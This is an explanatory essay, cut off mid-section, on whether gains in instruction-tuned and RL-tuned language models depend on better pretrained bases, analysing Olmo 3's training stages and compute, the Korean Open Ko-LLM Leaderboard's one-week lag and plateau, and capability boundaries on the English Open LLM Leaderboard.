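# Whether progress in instruction-tuned and RL-tuned language models depends on better pretrained base models

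## Base models, post-training and three meanings of dependence

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers usually build one in two steps. They first pretrain the network on trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. They then post-train the base model through a series of shorter training runs, turning it into the chatbot or reasoning model people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with pre-training supplying broad information and post-training refining the base model for a particular use.

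Developers often credit recent progress to post-training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that most of the improvements in his company's Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came in post-training, but also that a bigger base model was on its way. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who also worked on the Olmo 3 models described below, quotes the remark in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. If tuning brought the gains, it is unclear how much the bigger base matters. The answer depends on which of at least three claims people mean by "depends on the base". Knowing what happens at each stage of training helps to distinguish them.

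### One model through the stages

Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), is a good example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released its data, code and intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the model was trained.

Pretraining starts from an untrained network and uses 5.5 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs, code and mathematical text. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to lower this loss. Nobody labels the text, and the loss doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A common estimate of the compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which here gives about 10²⁴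 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Mid-training keeps the training objective but changes the data. The Olmo team chose 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answer text, trained two copies of the model on them and averaged the weights. The team then trained the model to handle longer inputs, using a further 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The resulting model still counts as the base model, even though roughly 14 per cent of the first 100 billion tokens were instructions with responses and worked reasoning. So a "base model" in 2026 has been trained on more than raw web text.

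Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on about 2.25 million prompts, each paired with a full response that includes a long chain of reasoning. The objective is still next-token prediction, but every example now demonstrates the behaviour the developer wants.

Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of responses instead of single demonstrations. Each of 200,000 prompts is paired with a preferred response and a rejected one, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Neither response has to be excellent, because the model learns from the contrast between them.

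The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model now writes its own answers, to about 105,000 prompts, and an automatic check scores them. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with a reference; for code, it runs tests. (Some of Olmo's prompts are open-ended chat, where another language model acts as judge, so the label is a little generous.) The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

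advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. The update then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Much of the debate about what reinforcement learning can add to a base model stems from this arithmetic.

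*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) that each stage took. The percentages below are calculated from its counts for the final training runs of the 32B Think model.

| Stage | Training data | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 1,050,287 | 86.3% |
| Mid-training, with long-context extension | two runs of 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion more | 52,555 | 4.3% |
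| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million examples, two runs | 18,070 | 1.5% |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | 661 | 0.05% |
| RLVR | about 105,000 prompts | 95,900 | 7.9% |

The RLVR figure amounts to about 18 days on the 224 GPUs that the Olmo team used for this stage. Ettinger and colleagues report about five days for the first release and another 21 for an improved version, Olmo 3.1 Think, so the figure probably reflects the longer effort. If only the five-day run were counted, reinforcement learning would take about 2 per cent. GPU-hours also overstate how much arithmetic this stage involves, because the GPUs that update the weights spend about three quarters of their time waiting for the model to finish writing answers.

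Each training stage's share of GPU-hours also depends on what is counted. Across the whole Olmo 3 family, Morrison and colleagues found that 82 per cent of GPU-hours went to experiments, failed runs and other development work. Including that work lowers pretraining's share from about 86 per cent to 49 per cent and raises reinforcement learning's share from 8 per cent to 17 per cent. The shares differ again for a team that starts from somebody else's model. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for RLVR and 327 for all other training, but these figures exclude the original pretraining of the models it adapted.

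The order of stages also varies. The K2 Team post-trained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, by training five specialists with reinforcement learning, merging their weights and only then applying supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took 8.6 days and the reinforcement learning took 4.7.

### Two gains that are easy to credit to the wrong stage

Distillation means training a model on outputs from another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). It can happen at any stage of training, which makes it hard to account for. Much of the reasoning in Olmo's fine-tuning data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two models from other developers. In Olmo's preference pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model the rejected one. Its mid-training data also included teacher-generated text. The K2 Team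 made about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining itself.

All this makes it harder to attribute gains to a single stage of training. When a model improves after fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, the gain occurs in post-training but depends partly on the teacher's own pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the developer uses the same solutions in mid-training instead, the gain shows up as a better base model. A developer can therefore keep improving its models for a while without pretraining new ones, provided that someone else does that pretraining.

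The other source of gain is extra computation when the model answers, which changes no weights. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and take the most common one. Scores therefore depend on how much computation is allowed. The Olmo team capped answers at 32,768 tokens for every model it compared, and acknowledged that some models would probably do better with more. The K2 Team allows 128,000 tokens for its earlier model, K2-V2.

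The effects of reinforcement learning are also hard to separate from those of computation at answering time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that scaling up reinforcement learning helps mainly because it lets models use longer outputs productively. Epoch AI finds the framing useful but says there is little data on this kind of scaling. If Ord is right, some of the apparent improvement in models comes from thinking for longer, which requires extra computation for every question. A comparison between a base model and its tuned version should give both the same token budget, or at least report the difference.

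### The ordering, ceiling and stall claims

Write S(B, R) for the score that a model reaches when a developer applies post-training recipe R to base model B.

The ordering claim is that better bases give better tuned models under the same post-training. If B₂ is better than B₁, then S(B₂, R) is higher than S(B₁, R). Testing this requires a measure of "better", because a base can be stronger than another in general knowledge but weaker in mathematics. "The same post-training" is also hard to define. A recipe developed on one base may put another at a disadvantage, and the comparison then measures how well the recipe suits each base as well as how good each base is. The Olmo team tried several learning rates because it had no theory that would give the right settings for a particular base. In *K2-Horizon*, the mathematics recipe made the smallest model's answers lose too much variety, and the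 team had to alternate mathematics with coding.

The ceiling claim, which concerns abilities rather than rankings, holds that post-training cannot give a model abilities that its base does not already have in some form. Lambert defends a mild version of this claim, which he calls elicitation. In his view, post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already latent in the base. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine and then gains a lot of speed through aerodynamics and other adjustments. On this view, large gains from post-training are consistent with the ceiling claim, since a base may contain far more ability than it ordinarily shows.

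The usual objection is that post-training also teaches specific skills, since developers would otherwise have little reason to build fine-tuning sets with millions of mathematics problems. Lambert grants in Interconnects that post-training can teach new skills, but he thinks that elicitation is far more efficient for now, and that the hard part is knowing whether a skill is entirely new.

To test the claim, one has to say how rarely a base model may succeed and still count as having the ability "in some form". Without such a threshold the claim is empty, because a language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible string of tokens, so every base model already "has" every answer. The claim is also much more plausible for RLVR than for distillation. RLVR can only reinforce answers that the model itself produces, and the reward gives no learning signal when none of them is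 right, as in the zero-advantage case above. Even so, repeated rounds might make rare successes common and so let the model solve harder problems. In distillation, the teacher's solutions can contain things that the student would practically never have written.

The stall claim is that without new base models, progress in tuned models soon stops, even if developers keep improving their tuning recipes. This is the claim that matters most to anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning alone can keep raising capability. The following invented scores, out of 100, show why the ordering claim does not settle the stall claim.

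| | Early recipe | Later recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Older base | 40 | 62 |
| Newer base | 50 | 70 |

The newer base scores higher in both columns, so the ordering claim holds. But the older base gained 22 points without new pretraining, and with the later recipe it scores higher than the newer base does with the early one. The stall claim is therefore false over this period. It could still come true later, for example if a third recipe raised the older base only from 62 to 63, so the claim has to specify how soon the stall would happen.

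The table is not evidence for or against the ceiling claim. Perhaps the older base could already solve those 22 extra problems in one attempt out of fifty, and the later recipe only made it solve them reliably. In that case there is a ceiling, but it is high enough that tuned models can improve for years before they reach it. Conversely, post-training might be able to teach new abilities in principle, but progress could still stall because developers run out of problems that a program can check.

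### What would count as evidence

Leaderboard histories record the best scores of base and tuned models over time. If tuned records rise only after base records do, that fits the stall claim. On a Korean leaderboard, for example, tuned models seemed to trail base models by a week. But the developers who set records tend to use the latest recipe on the latest base, so a leaderboard would show the 40 and then the 70 from the table above and omit the other two cells. It also doesn't show what an older base could still have achieved after people abandoned it.

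Researchers can test the ordering claim more directly by applying one recipe to several bases, which fills in a column of the table. They can test the ceiling claim by drawing many answers from the base, checking whether at least one is correct (a measure called pass@k, for k answers), and comparing the tuned model on the same problems. This second test is limited because most developers do not disclose their pretraining data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points out that nobody can then establish which reasoning skills the base had already picked up.

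Researchers can control what a base model is trained on by building it from scratch. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 100 million parameters on machine-generated arithmetic word problems that need two to ten operations, then applied reinforcement learning to sets of problems that included longer ones. They generated every problem themselves and kept the data for each stage separate, so they knew exactly what the base was trained on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) instead looks for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which helps in comparing the benefit of a better base with that of more tuning. These controlled experiments are less realistic because the models are tiny by commercial standards.

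The most direct evidence on the stall claim is a series of releases, months apart, that a developer built on the same base. Each new release adds a cell to a single row of the table. But the developer has to say that the base stayed the same, and outsiders need to know whether the later releases learned from a stronger teacher or simply write longer answers. Amodei's remark about Claude 3.7 is rather weak evidence of this kind, because it comes from the company selling the model and doesn't separate out the effects of a stronger teacher or longer answers.

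## The Korean leaderboard where tuned models trailed base models by a week

In 2024 two researchers at Upstage, a Korean AI company, argued for something close to the stall claim. They used the public results of the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of Korean language models that Upstage ran with a government body, the National Information Society Agency. Developers submitted models, the organisers ran the same tests on each one, and the scores appeared on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed roughly the first five months, from the launch in late September 2023 to mid-February 2024. *Understanding LLM Development Through Longitudinal Study* (Park and Kim, 2024) extended the analysis to eleven months and 1,769 models.

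Park and Kim found that instruction-tuned scores rose about a week after pretrained scores did. When pretrained scores levelled off after April 2024, instruction-tuned and RL-tuned models stopped improving as well. They conclude that "further improvements in pretrained models are necessary for advancing model capabilities". Whether the leaderboard record supports that conclusion depends on what the tests measured and what we can infer from a delay between two curves.

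### What the leaderboard measured

The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on five tasks, collectively called Ko-H5. Ko-ARC consists of science questions. Ko-HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell what would most plausibly happen next in an everyday situation. Ko-MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, Ko-TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over common falsehoods, and Ko-CommonGen v2 tests common sense as Korean speakers would understand it. Ko-MMLU is the largest, with about 14,000 questions, and the two smallest have about 800 each.

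Only one of the leaderboard's five benchmarks, Ko-CommonGen v2, was originally Korean. The organisers translated the other four from English with GPT-4, and 35 reviewers then corrected three of them at a cost of $80,000. The fourth, Ko-HellaSwag, was not manually reviewed because checking its 10,000 questions would have cost an estimated $720,000.

*Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies all five tasks as logit-based, meaning that the model doesn't write an answer. Instead, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. This helps in comparing base models with tuned ones, because a base model that can't follow instructions can still take the test and no model gains by writing a longer answer. But a tuned model gets no credit for following instructions, writing clearly or working through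 a problem before answering, which are much of what post-training is for.

The organisers kept the Korean test questions private so that developers could not train on them. Park and colleagues compared the questions with three training sets popular among the leaderboard's top models and found less than 1 per cent overlap with each. But the English originals of four tasks were public, and a developer could have trained on them, or on someone else's translation, without creating much word-for-word overlap. In Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard* (2024), the organisers worried that many leaderboard models were tuned specifically to do well on the tests.

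Park and colleagues used model cards, the descriptions developers upload with their models, to sort submissions into pretrained, instruction-tuned and RL-tuned. Of the 772 submissions the team checked, 62 per cent had some problem with the card: 35 per cent had no card, 16 per cent had one shorter than 200 characters, and 8 per cent lacked a licence. Missing cards might have made the sorting less accurate, though missing licences would not. Park and colleagues warn that the RL-tuned label in particular was inaccurate, so they concentrate on the other two types.

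### How the one-week lag was measured

During the first five months, the best scores stayed flat for stretches and then jumped, usually at the same time as advances in the wider field. When Park and colleagues plotted the model types separately, scores for instruction-tuned models rose shortly after those for pretrained models.

They then calculated how closely the two curves matched at different delays. If B(t) is the pretrained score in week t and T(t) is the instruction-tuned score, the calculation for a delay of n weeks is:

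r(n) = correlation between B(t) and T(t + n)

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of numbers lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Park and colleagues show r(n) for delays of zero to six weeks in a bar chart whose correlation axis runs from 0.5 to 1, but they don't print the values. They describe the correlation as very high for delays of zero to two weeks and falling after that.

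The chart does not single out a lag of one week. Park and Kim give that figure in the later study, where they attribute it to the earlier one and add that the pattern held for all eleven months. Since scores were flat from April 2024, nearly all the jumps that support the pattern must have come before then.

The correlation also uses score levels rather than weekly changes, which makes the lag harder to measure. If base scores rose by one point a week and tuned scores by two, for unrelated reasons, the levels would correlate perfectly at every delay. The Korean correlation falls after two weeks, which steady rises would not produce, so it contains some information about timing. Levels still show timing less clearly than changes do. If base scores jumped once, halfway through 20 weeks, and tuned scores made the same jump a week later, the correlation between levels would be 0.90 with no delay,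 1.00 at one week and 0.89 at two weeks. The correlation between weekly changes would be 1.00 at one week and close to zero with no delay or at two weeks. A true lag of one week would therefore look much like the plateau that Park and colleagues report, but so would a somewhat shorter or longer one.

The estimate is based on little data. The first study covered about 20 weeks, which leaves only 14 pairs of scores at a six-week delay. Scores stayed flat in most of those weeks, so the result depends on a few jumps.

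The dates are also uncertain, which makes it hard to be confident about a one-week lag. Park and colleagues report that the best Ko-HellaSwag score took about six weeks to reach 60 out of 100, whereas Park and Kim report about ten, a difference of four weeks. Park and colleagues also report that the best Ko-ARC score was still below 60 in mid-February 2024, but Park and Kim date that milestone to week 17, in late January. Neither study explains the differences, though revisions to the record may be part of the reason. In a notice, Korea University NLP & AI Lab, which supplied Ko-CommonGen v2, announced that the organisers would delete all existing scores and re-evaluate the models when they added that task.

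### What a lag can say about dependence

Even a precisely measured lag would be weak evidence for the stall claim, because nobody can submit a tuned version of a base model before the base exists. Its length mostly depends on how quickly developers can tune a fairly small model and get it through the evaluation queue, which ran on 16 GPUs. If a company released a base model and its chat version on the same day, the lag would disappear, but the chat version would depend on the base just as much.

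The quick follow-up is some evidence for the ordering claim, because a week is too short for most teams to develop a new post-training recipe. The developers who set the new tuned records had probably applied data and methods they already had to a better base, and the result beat the best models tuned from older bases. This is roughly an uncontrolled test of the ordering claim. Its main weakness is that the leaderboard record tracks only the best scores. If the usual recipe had failed on some new and stronger base, the best tuned score would have stayed the same and the record would not show the failure.

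To assess the stall claim, we need to know how much of the tuned models' gain came from better bases and how much from better tuning. Lagged correlation can't separate the two, even when it uses weekly changes. In an invented 20-week example, the best base score jumps once, by 10 points. In case A, tuned scores make the same jump a week later and otherwise stay flat. In case B, they make the same jump a week later and also gain one point every week from better tuning.

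| Weekly change in points | Base | Tuned, case A | Tuned, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of the base jump | +10 | 0 | +1 |
| One week later | 0 | +10 | +11 |
| Each of the other 18 weeks | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total over 20 weeks | +10 | +10 | +30 |

At a delay of one week, the correlation between the weekly changes is exactly 1 in both cases, because the calculation subtracts each series' average and so removes the steady extra point. Yet post-training supplies 20 of the 30 points gained in case B and none in case A. Correlating the scores themselves instead of their weekly changes does not help much. If the jump comes halfway through the period, the one-week correlation in case B is still about 0.96.

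The two cases look different only while base models aren't improving, because tuned models then keep improving in case B but not in case A. The informative part of the Korean record is therefore the period after April 2024, when the best base scores had stopped rising.

### Why scores levelled off after April 2024

On its face, this period looks like case A. Park and Kim report that pretrained scores stabilised and that both types of tuned model then did not improve. The earlier record looks similar, since Park and colleagues found repeated flat stretches between jumps, whereas we would expect a gradual rise in case B. Tuning by many independent developers evidently did not make Ko-H5 scores rise steadily.

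Results by model size support the same conclusion. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters barely improved in eleven months. Those with 3 to 7 billion improved at first and then levelled off, and those with 7 to 14 billion kept improving until about April. If post-training could easily have made up for a small base on these tests, the smallest models should have improved more than they did. The leaderboard capped submissions at 30 billion parameters, so its results don't show what tuning could do for much larger models.

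Park and Kim think a lack of new, high-performing Korean pretrained models probably caused the plateau. They note that pretrained models fell from 37 per cent of submissions at the start to none by August 2024. The decline probably looks steeper than it was. A new leaderboard begins with a backlog of existing models, and Upstage counted more than 100 entries in the first two weeks, so the early share may have been unusually high. The August figure covers very little time, because Upstage's *Announcement* (2024) set the end of the first season for 2 August. At July's rate of about four submissions a day, that would mean around eight models. Even if one model in ten were still pretrained, there would be a 43 per cent chance of finding none among eight.

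The explanation also assumes that progress on the leaderboard required Korean bases. But according to Hugging Face, strong entries in February 2024 included models that developers had tuned from Llama 2, Yi and Mistral, three families from outside Korea. So the explanation works only if there was no better foreign base that could be tuned for Korean, or if nobody submitted models tuned from one. Park and Kim do not trace the best tuned models back to their bases, so we can't tell from their study whether either was true. On the much larger English leaderboard, many developers went on tuning older bases after better ones had appeared.

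All the researchers on both studies worked at Upstage, which ran the leaderboard and develops its own model, SOLAR. Their call for more work on pretrained models suits a company that builds them. That doesn't discredit the data, but it makes other explanations for the plateau worth examining closely.

One such explanation is that some tests had become too easy to register further progress. Park and Kim report how many weeks after launch the best score on each task reached various levels:

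| Task | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko-ARC | 6 | 17 | 17 | not reached |
| Ko-HellaSwag | 0 | 10 | 24 | 26 |
| Ko-MMLU | 13 | 26 | not reached | not reached |
| Ko-TruthfulQA | 0 | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Ko-CommonGen v2 | 0 | 1 | not reached | not reached |

Ko-HellaSwag and Ko-TruthfulQA may have had little room left for improvement by the spring, but the other three tasks still had plenty in principle. Ko-MMLU and Ko-CommonGen v2 never reached 70, so saturation can explain only part of a plateau in the average. The table also shows that progress ended abruptly, with no task reaching another of these marks in the four months after week 26, the last week of March 2024.

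Another possible explanation is that people were submitting fewer models. Kim and colleagues report that submissions peaked in November and December 2023, declined from January and were down to 123 in July 2024. The best score among many attempts tends to rise with the number of attempts, even when the typical attempt gets no better. If all 1,769 models had been random draws from the same pool, July's 123 would have had only a 7 per cent chance of including the best one. The early rise and the later flattening could thus partly reflect the number of submissions.

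Kim and colleagues attribute the decline in submissions to dissatisfaction with a leaderboard whose scores no longer matched models' usefulness. The plateau cannot have started the decline, which began about three months earlier. Falling submissions do not fully explain the plateau either. Three tasks reached new highs in March, after submissions had been falling for over two months, so a smaller group of developers could evidently still set records.

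Those March records may partly reflect tuning aimed narrowly at the tests. The best Ko-HellaSwag score rose from 70 to 80 in about two weeks, and the best Ko-TruthfulQA score reached 80 in the same fortnight. A new base model could also produce gains like these. Kim and colleagues reproduce answers from one of the first season's top-ranking models, and those answers contain awkward phrases, stray symbols and inconsistent language. If developers had raised the top scores by fitting their models to the tests, a later model could be better for users and still fall short of the record, so the curve would be flat even while tuned models improved.

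The finding is least certain for RL-tuned models. Park and colleagues had excluded these models because their labels were unreliable, but Park and Kim include them in the plateau. Even with perfect labels, the result would provide little evidence about RLVR, because the tests gave models no chance to reason before answering and the season ended before DeepSeek reported large RLVR gains on a fixed base model.

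The format of the tests seems the most serious of these difficulties. Ko-H5 rewards a model for knowing facts and for assigning high probability to the right continuation, and models learn both mainly in pretraining. Tuned scores on such tests should therefore follow base scores closely, even in a period when tuning was making models much more useful. The plateau is decent evidence for a narrow form of the stall claim: with the tuning methods that Korean developers used in 2024, small models did not keep gaining on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests without better bases. It does not support Park and Kim's conclusion about model capabilities in general.

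### The second season and later Korean models

A change of tests in the leaderboard's second season broke the series that could have shown whether tuned models continued to stall. Upstage scheduled the new season to open on 12 August 2024 and replaced all five Ko-H5 tasks with nine others, so scores from before and after August are on different scales. It also said it would re-evaluate every model from the first season.

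Three of the nine new tasks made models write their answers: Ko-GSM8K (school mathematics), Ko-IFEval (following instructions) and Ko-EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence in conversation). Among the models that Kim and colleagues re-evaluated, first-season scores had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on the new logit-based tasks, but only 0.36 with scores on the written ones. A correlation of 0.36 means that first-season scores account for about 13 per cent of the variation in written scores. A plateau on the old tests is therefore little evidence of whether models were still improving at written tasks. Kim and colleagues add that base models are more likely than tuned ones to fail when they have to write an answer, so tuning matters most on the kind of task that the first season lacked.

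Changing the tests also changed which base models looked good. Among pretrained models, first-season and second-season scores had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.65 among fine-tuned models. This weakens the ordering claim as well as the stall claim. A developer who picked the top base model from the first season's ranking might have picked one that was ordinary on the second season's tests.

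The new season did not run long enough to provide a replacement series. In Chanjun's pinned notice, *Evaluation of Submitted Models*, the organisers told developers that new submissions would have to wait until they had re-evaluated the first season's models, and that they were looking for more computing capacity. A user later replied that no model had finished processing since 14 November 2024, about three months after the planned start.

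Korean developers kept producing competitive models. In November 2024 a model from the Korean company N3N led the category for models under 11 billion parameters on the second version of the English Open LLM Leaderboard, according to The Asia Business Daily's *N3N Achieves First Place Worldwide in Korea for 'Open LLM Leaderboard 2'*. Its average score was 32.02, ahead of models from Microsoft (29.67), Google (28.86) and Meta (28.2). The newspaper calls the model self-developed, which could mean that N3N pretrained it from scratch or that it tuned another developer's base. The result would count against the stall claim only if N3N tuned another developer's base and that base was an old one.

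## Thousands of tuned models on the English Open LLM Leaderboard

The Korean leaderboard's history consists of record scores, so it can't show how far developers could have taken an older base with newer tuning. The English Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until 13 March 2025, is more informative, because it was much larger and developers kept submitting tuned versions of old and new bases side by side. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 5,000 of its results and ran the same tests on another 2,400 open models dating from April 2024 to March 2026. (Hanlin Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang who trained small models on arithmetic word problems.)

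They compare tuned models whose bases had similar pretraining compute and check whether the top scores at each compute level rise over time. If the scores rise, tuned models are improving without larger pretraining runs; otherwise, progress depends on using more pretraining compute, which is close to the stall claim.

### Placing each model by its pretraining compute

Every tuned model takes the compute estimate of its base. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so its pretraining compute is:

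6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Zhang and colleagues use the base-10 logarithm of this number, z, so an increase of 1 in z means ten times as much pretraining compute. Here z is 23.86, and it is the same for all the hundreds of models that developers tuned from Llama 3 8B, however much post-training they had.

Very different models can be close together on this scale. Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The scale works well in this case, because Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that the two base models perform about equally well.

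### How the capability boundary works

For each task, Zhang and colleagues fit a curve they call the capability boundary. At any given level of pretraining compute, 98 per cent of tuned models should score on or below it.

Ordinary curve-fitting would go through the middle of the scores, so they use a lopsided penalty called the pinball loss. If y is a model's score and q is the height of the curve at that model's compute, the penalty is:

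- 0.98 × (y − q) if the model scores above the curve
- 0.02 × (q − y) if it scores below

A model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the total, and a model 10 points below adds 0.2. With 100 models at the same compute, the total is lowest when two are above the curve and 98 are below. Raising the curve by one point from there would subtract 0.98 for each of the two models above and add 0.02 for each of the 98 below, leaving the total unchanged.

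The curve itself is an S-shape, or sigmoid:

q(z) = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so y₀ is the lowest score the curve can give (perhaps what a model would get by guessing), and y₀ + L is the highest. The number β sets how steeply scores rise with compute, and a sets where the rise happens.

Zhang and colleagues do not allow β to be negative, so the curve can never slope downwards. An upward slope is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the fit could still have come out flat. When they tested the fits on later models, a flat line, which ignores compute, had a pinball loss about a quarter higher than the sigmoid's. A more flexible rising curve did no better than the sigmoid.

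The obvious alternative is to track the best score at each level of compute, as the Korean studies did over time, but the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts. Suppose tuned models at some level of compute have scores that follow a bell curve, with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 such models would score about 55 on average, and the best of 200 about 67. The 98th percentile is about 60.5 in both cases. (Ten models are too few to estimate it directly, so the fitted curve also relies on models with somewhat more or less compute.)

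A single outlier can also distort the maximum. A model tuned from Llama 3.2 1B, named "Benchmaxx" by its developer, scored 48 per cent on the leaderboard's mathematics test, while the next best model from the same base scored 8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but training on the test questions is an obvious possible explanation. They argue that other developers usually copy real improvements, so an isolated high score is more likely to be a fluke or a form of cheating.

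The boundary therefore measures what good teams commonly achieve. It is less useful for testing the ceiling claim, because a single team with a new method could show that an ability is reachable, and its result might not change the 98th percentile.

### Four flat boundaries and two that moved

To see whether the boundaries moved, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters. They fitted a boundary to each period and counted how many models from the next period exceeded it. About 2 per cent should exceed it if nothing has changed. A higher share, such as 6 per cent, would mean that newer models are getting higher scores from the same pretraining compute.

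The boundary barely moved on four of the six tasks. It rose on MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult competition problems, and rose less on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Tuned models also improved most over their own base models on these two tasks.

| Task | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Movement over time | Gain over the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
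| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 0.828 | Some rise | Large |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 0.539 | Rise | Large |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 0.700 | Stable | Small |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.563 | Stable | Small |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 0.535 | Stable | Small |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.424 | Stable | Small |

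The last column compares each base model with the best model tuned from it, so the gains depend on the number of attempts. That probably inflates them, but it doesn't explain why they are so much larger on two of the tasks, because the same models were tested on all six.

The four flat boundaries are better evidence for the claim of a stall than the Korean plateau is. Even with new recipes and new base models, the top tuned models scored no higher for a given amount of pretraining compute. The 2,400 additional models also mostly stayed within the boundaries on these tasks, although some came out a year after the leaderboard closed.

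Zhang and colleagues emphasise the difference between knowledge and reasoning. They argue that scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro depend on the size of the base model, while post-training can raise mathematics scores much more. But BBH and MUSR mainly test reasoning, and their boundaries also stayed flat.

The test format may explain the pattern better. Models on this leaderboard write out answers only for IFEval and MATH Lvl 5. The other four tasks are logit-based, like those of the first Korean season, so the boundaries may be flat partly because these tasks don't measure what newer post-training teaches.

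The leaderboard's first version is a useful comparison with Korea because four of its six tests were the English originals of Korean ones. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method to it, the boundaries rose on several tests early on, but by the third of four periods they had stopped rising on all six. By then, extra pretraining compute made little or no difference on any test except MMLU, the general-knowledge test on which MMLU-Pro is based. They think the tests were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data. Park and Kim blamed the Korean plateau on a shortage of new Korean base models, but English scores levelled off on much the same tests without such a shortage.

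These results also bear on the ordering claim. Zhang and colleagues often found that a base model with more pretraining compute scored lower than one with less, while the boundary for tuned models rose with compute much more consistently. On MUSR, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but the best tuned versions of larger models scored higher. A base model's test scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will perform after tuning. Some of the difference in consistency comes from the method, though, because a boundary fitted to many models will inevitably be smoother than the scores of individual base models.

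### Small models in mathematics and general knowledge

Zhang and colleagues also looked at what models of a fixed size could achieve. They modelled the boundary q as a function of size and time:

logit(q) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg(t) + θxg(t)

Here logit(q) is log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of a correct answer, and x is the logarithm of the number of parameters. The term φ(t) is a gradual trend over time, and g(t) is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The effect of size is β in the early period and β + θ in the late one. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the fit gives:

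| | Earliest boundary at 13B | Latest boundary at 13B | Early size effect | Late size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Lvl 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Small models have almost caught up with larger ones in mathematics, but a larger base still helps considerably with general knowledge. Although the late size effect is larger for mathematics, a boundary of 0.94 leaves little room for improvement. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the size from 13 to 26 billion parameters would raise the boundary from 0.94 to about 0.96 on MATH Lvl 5, and from 0.52 to about 0.60 on MMLU-Pro.

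Some of the rise in mathematics from 0.03 to 0.94 must come from better base models rather than from post-training. The fit holds only the parameter count fixed, and developers had begun to pretrain small models on far more text. Pretraining Llama 2 7B took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and pretraining Llama 3 8B, which is barely larger, took nearly nine times as much.

On MMLU-Pro, the boundary at 13 billion parameters more than tripled, while the boundary at fixed compute hardly moved. The simplest explanation is that most of the gain came from longer pretraining. On MATH Lvl 5, the boundary rose even at fixed compute, so something besides the amount of pretraining must have helped.

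### Old and new base families after the leaderboard closed

The cause could still be better base models, if developers had learned to get more from the same pretraining compute. But if better tuning recipes were responsible, models from older families should also have exceeded the old boundary, since anyone could apply the tuning recipes of 2025 to a base from 2024.

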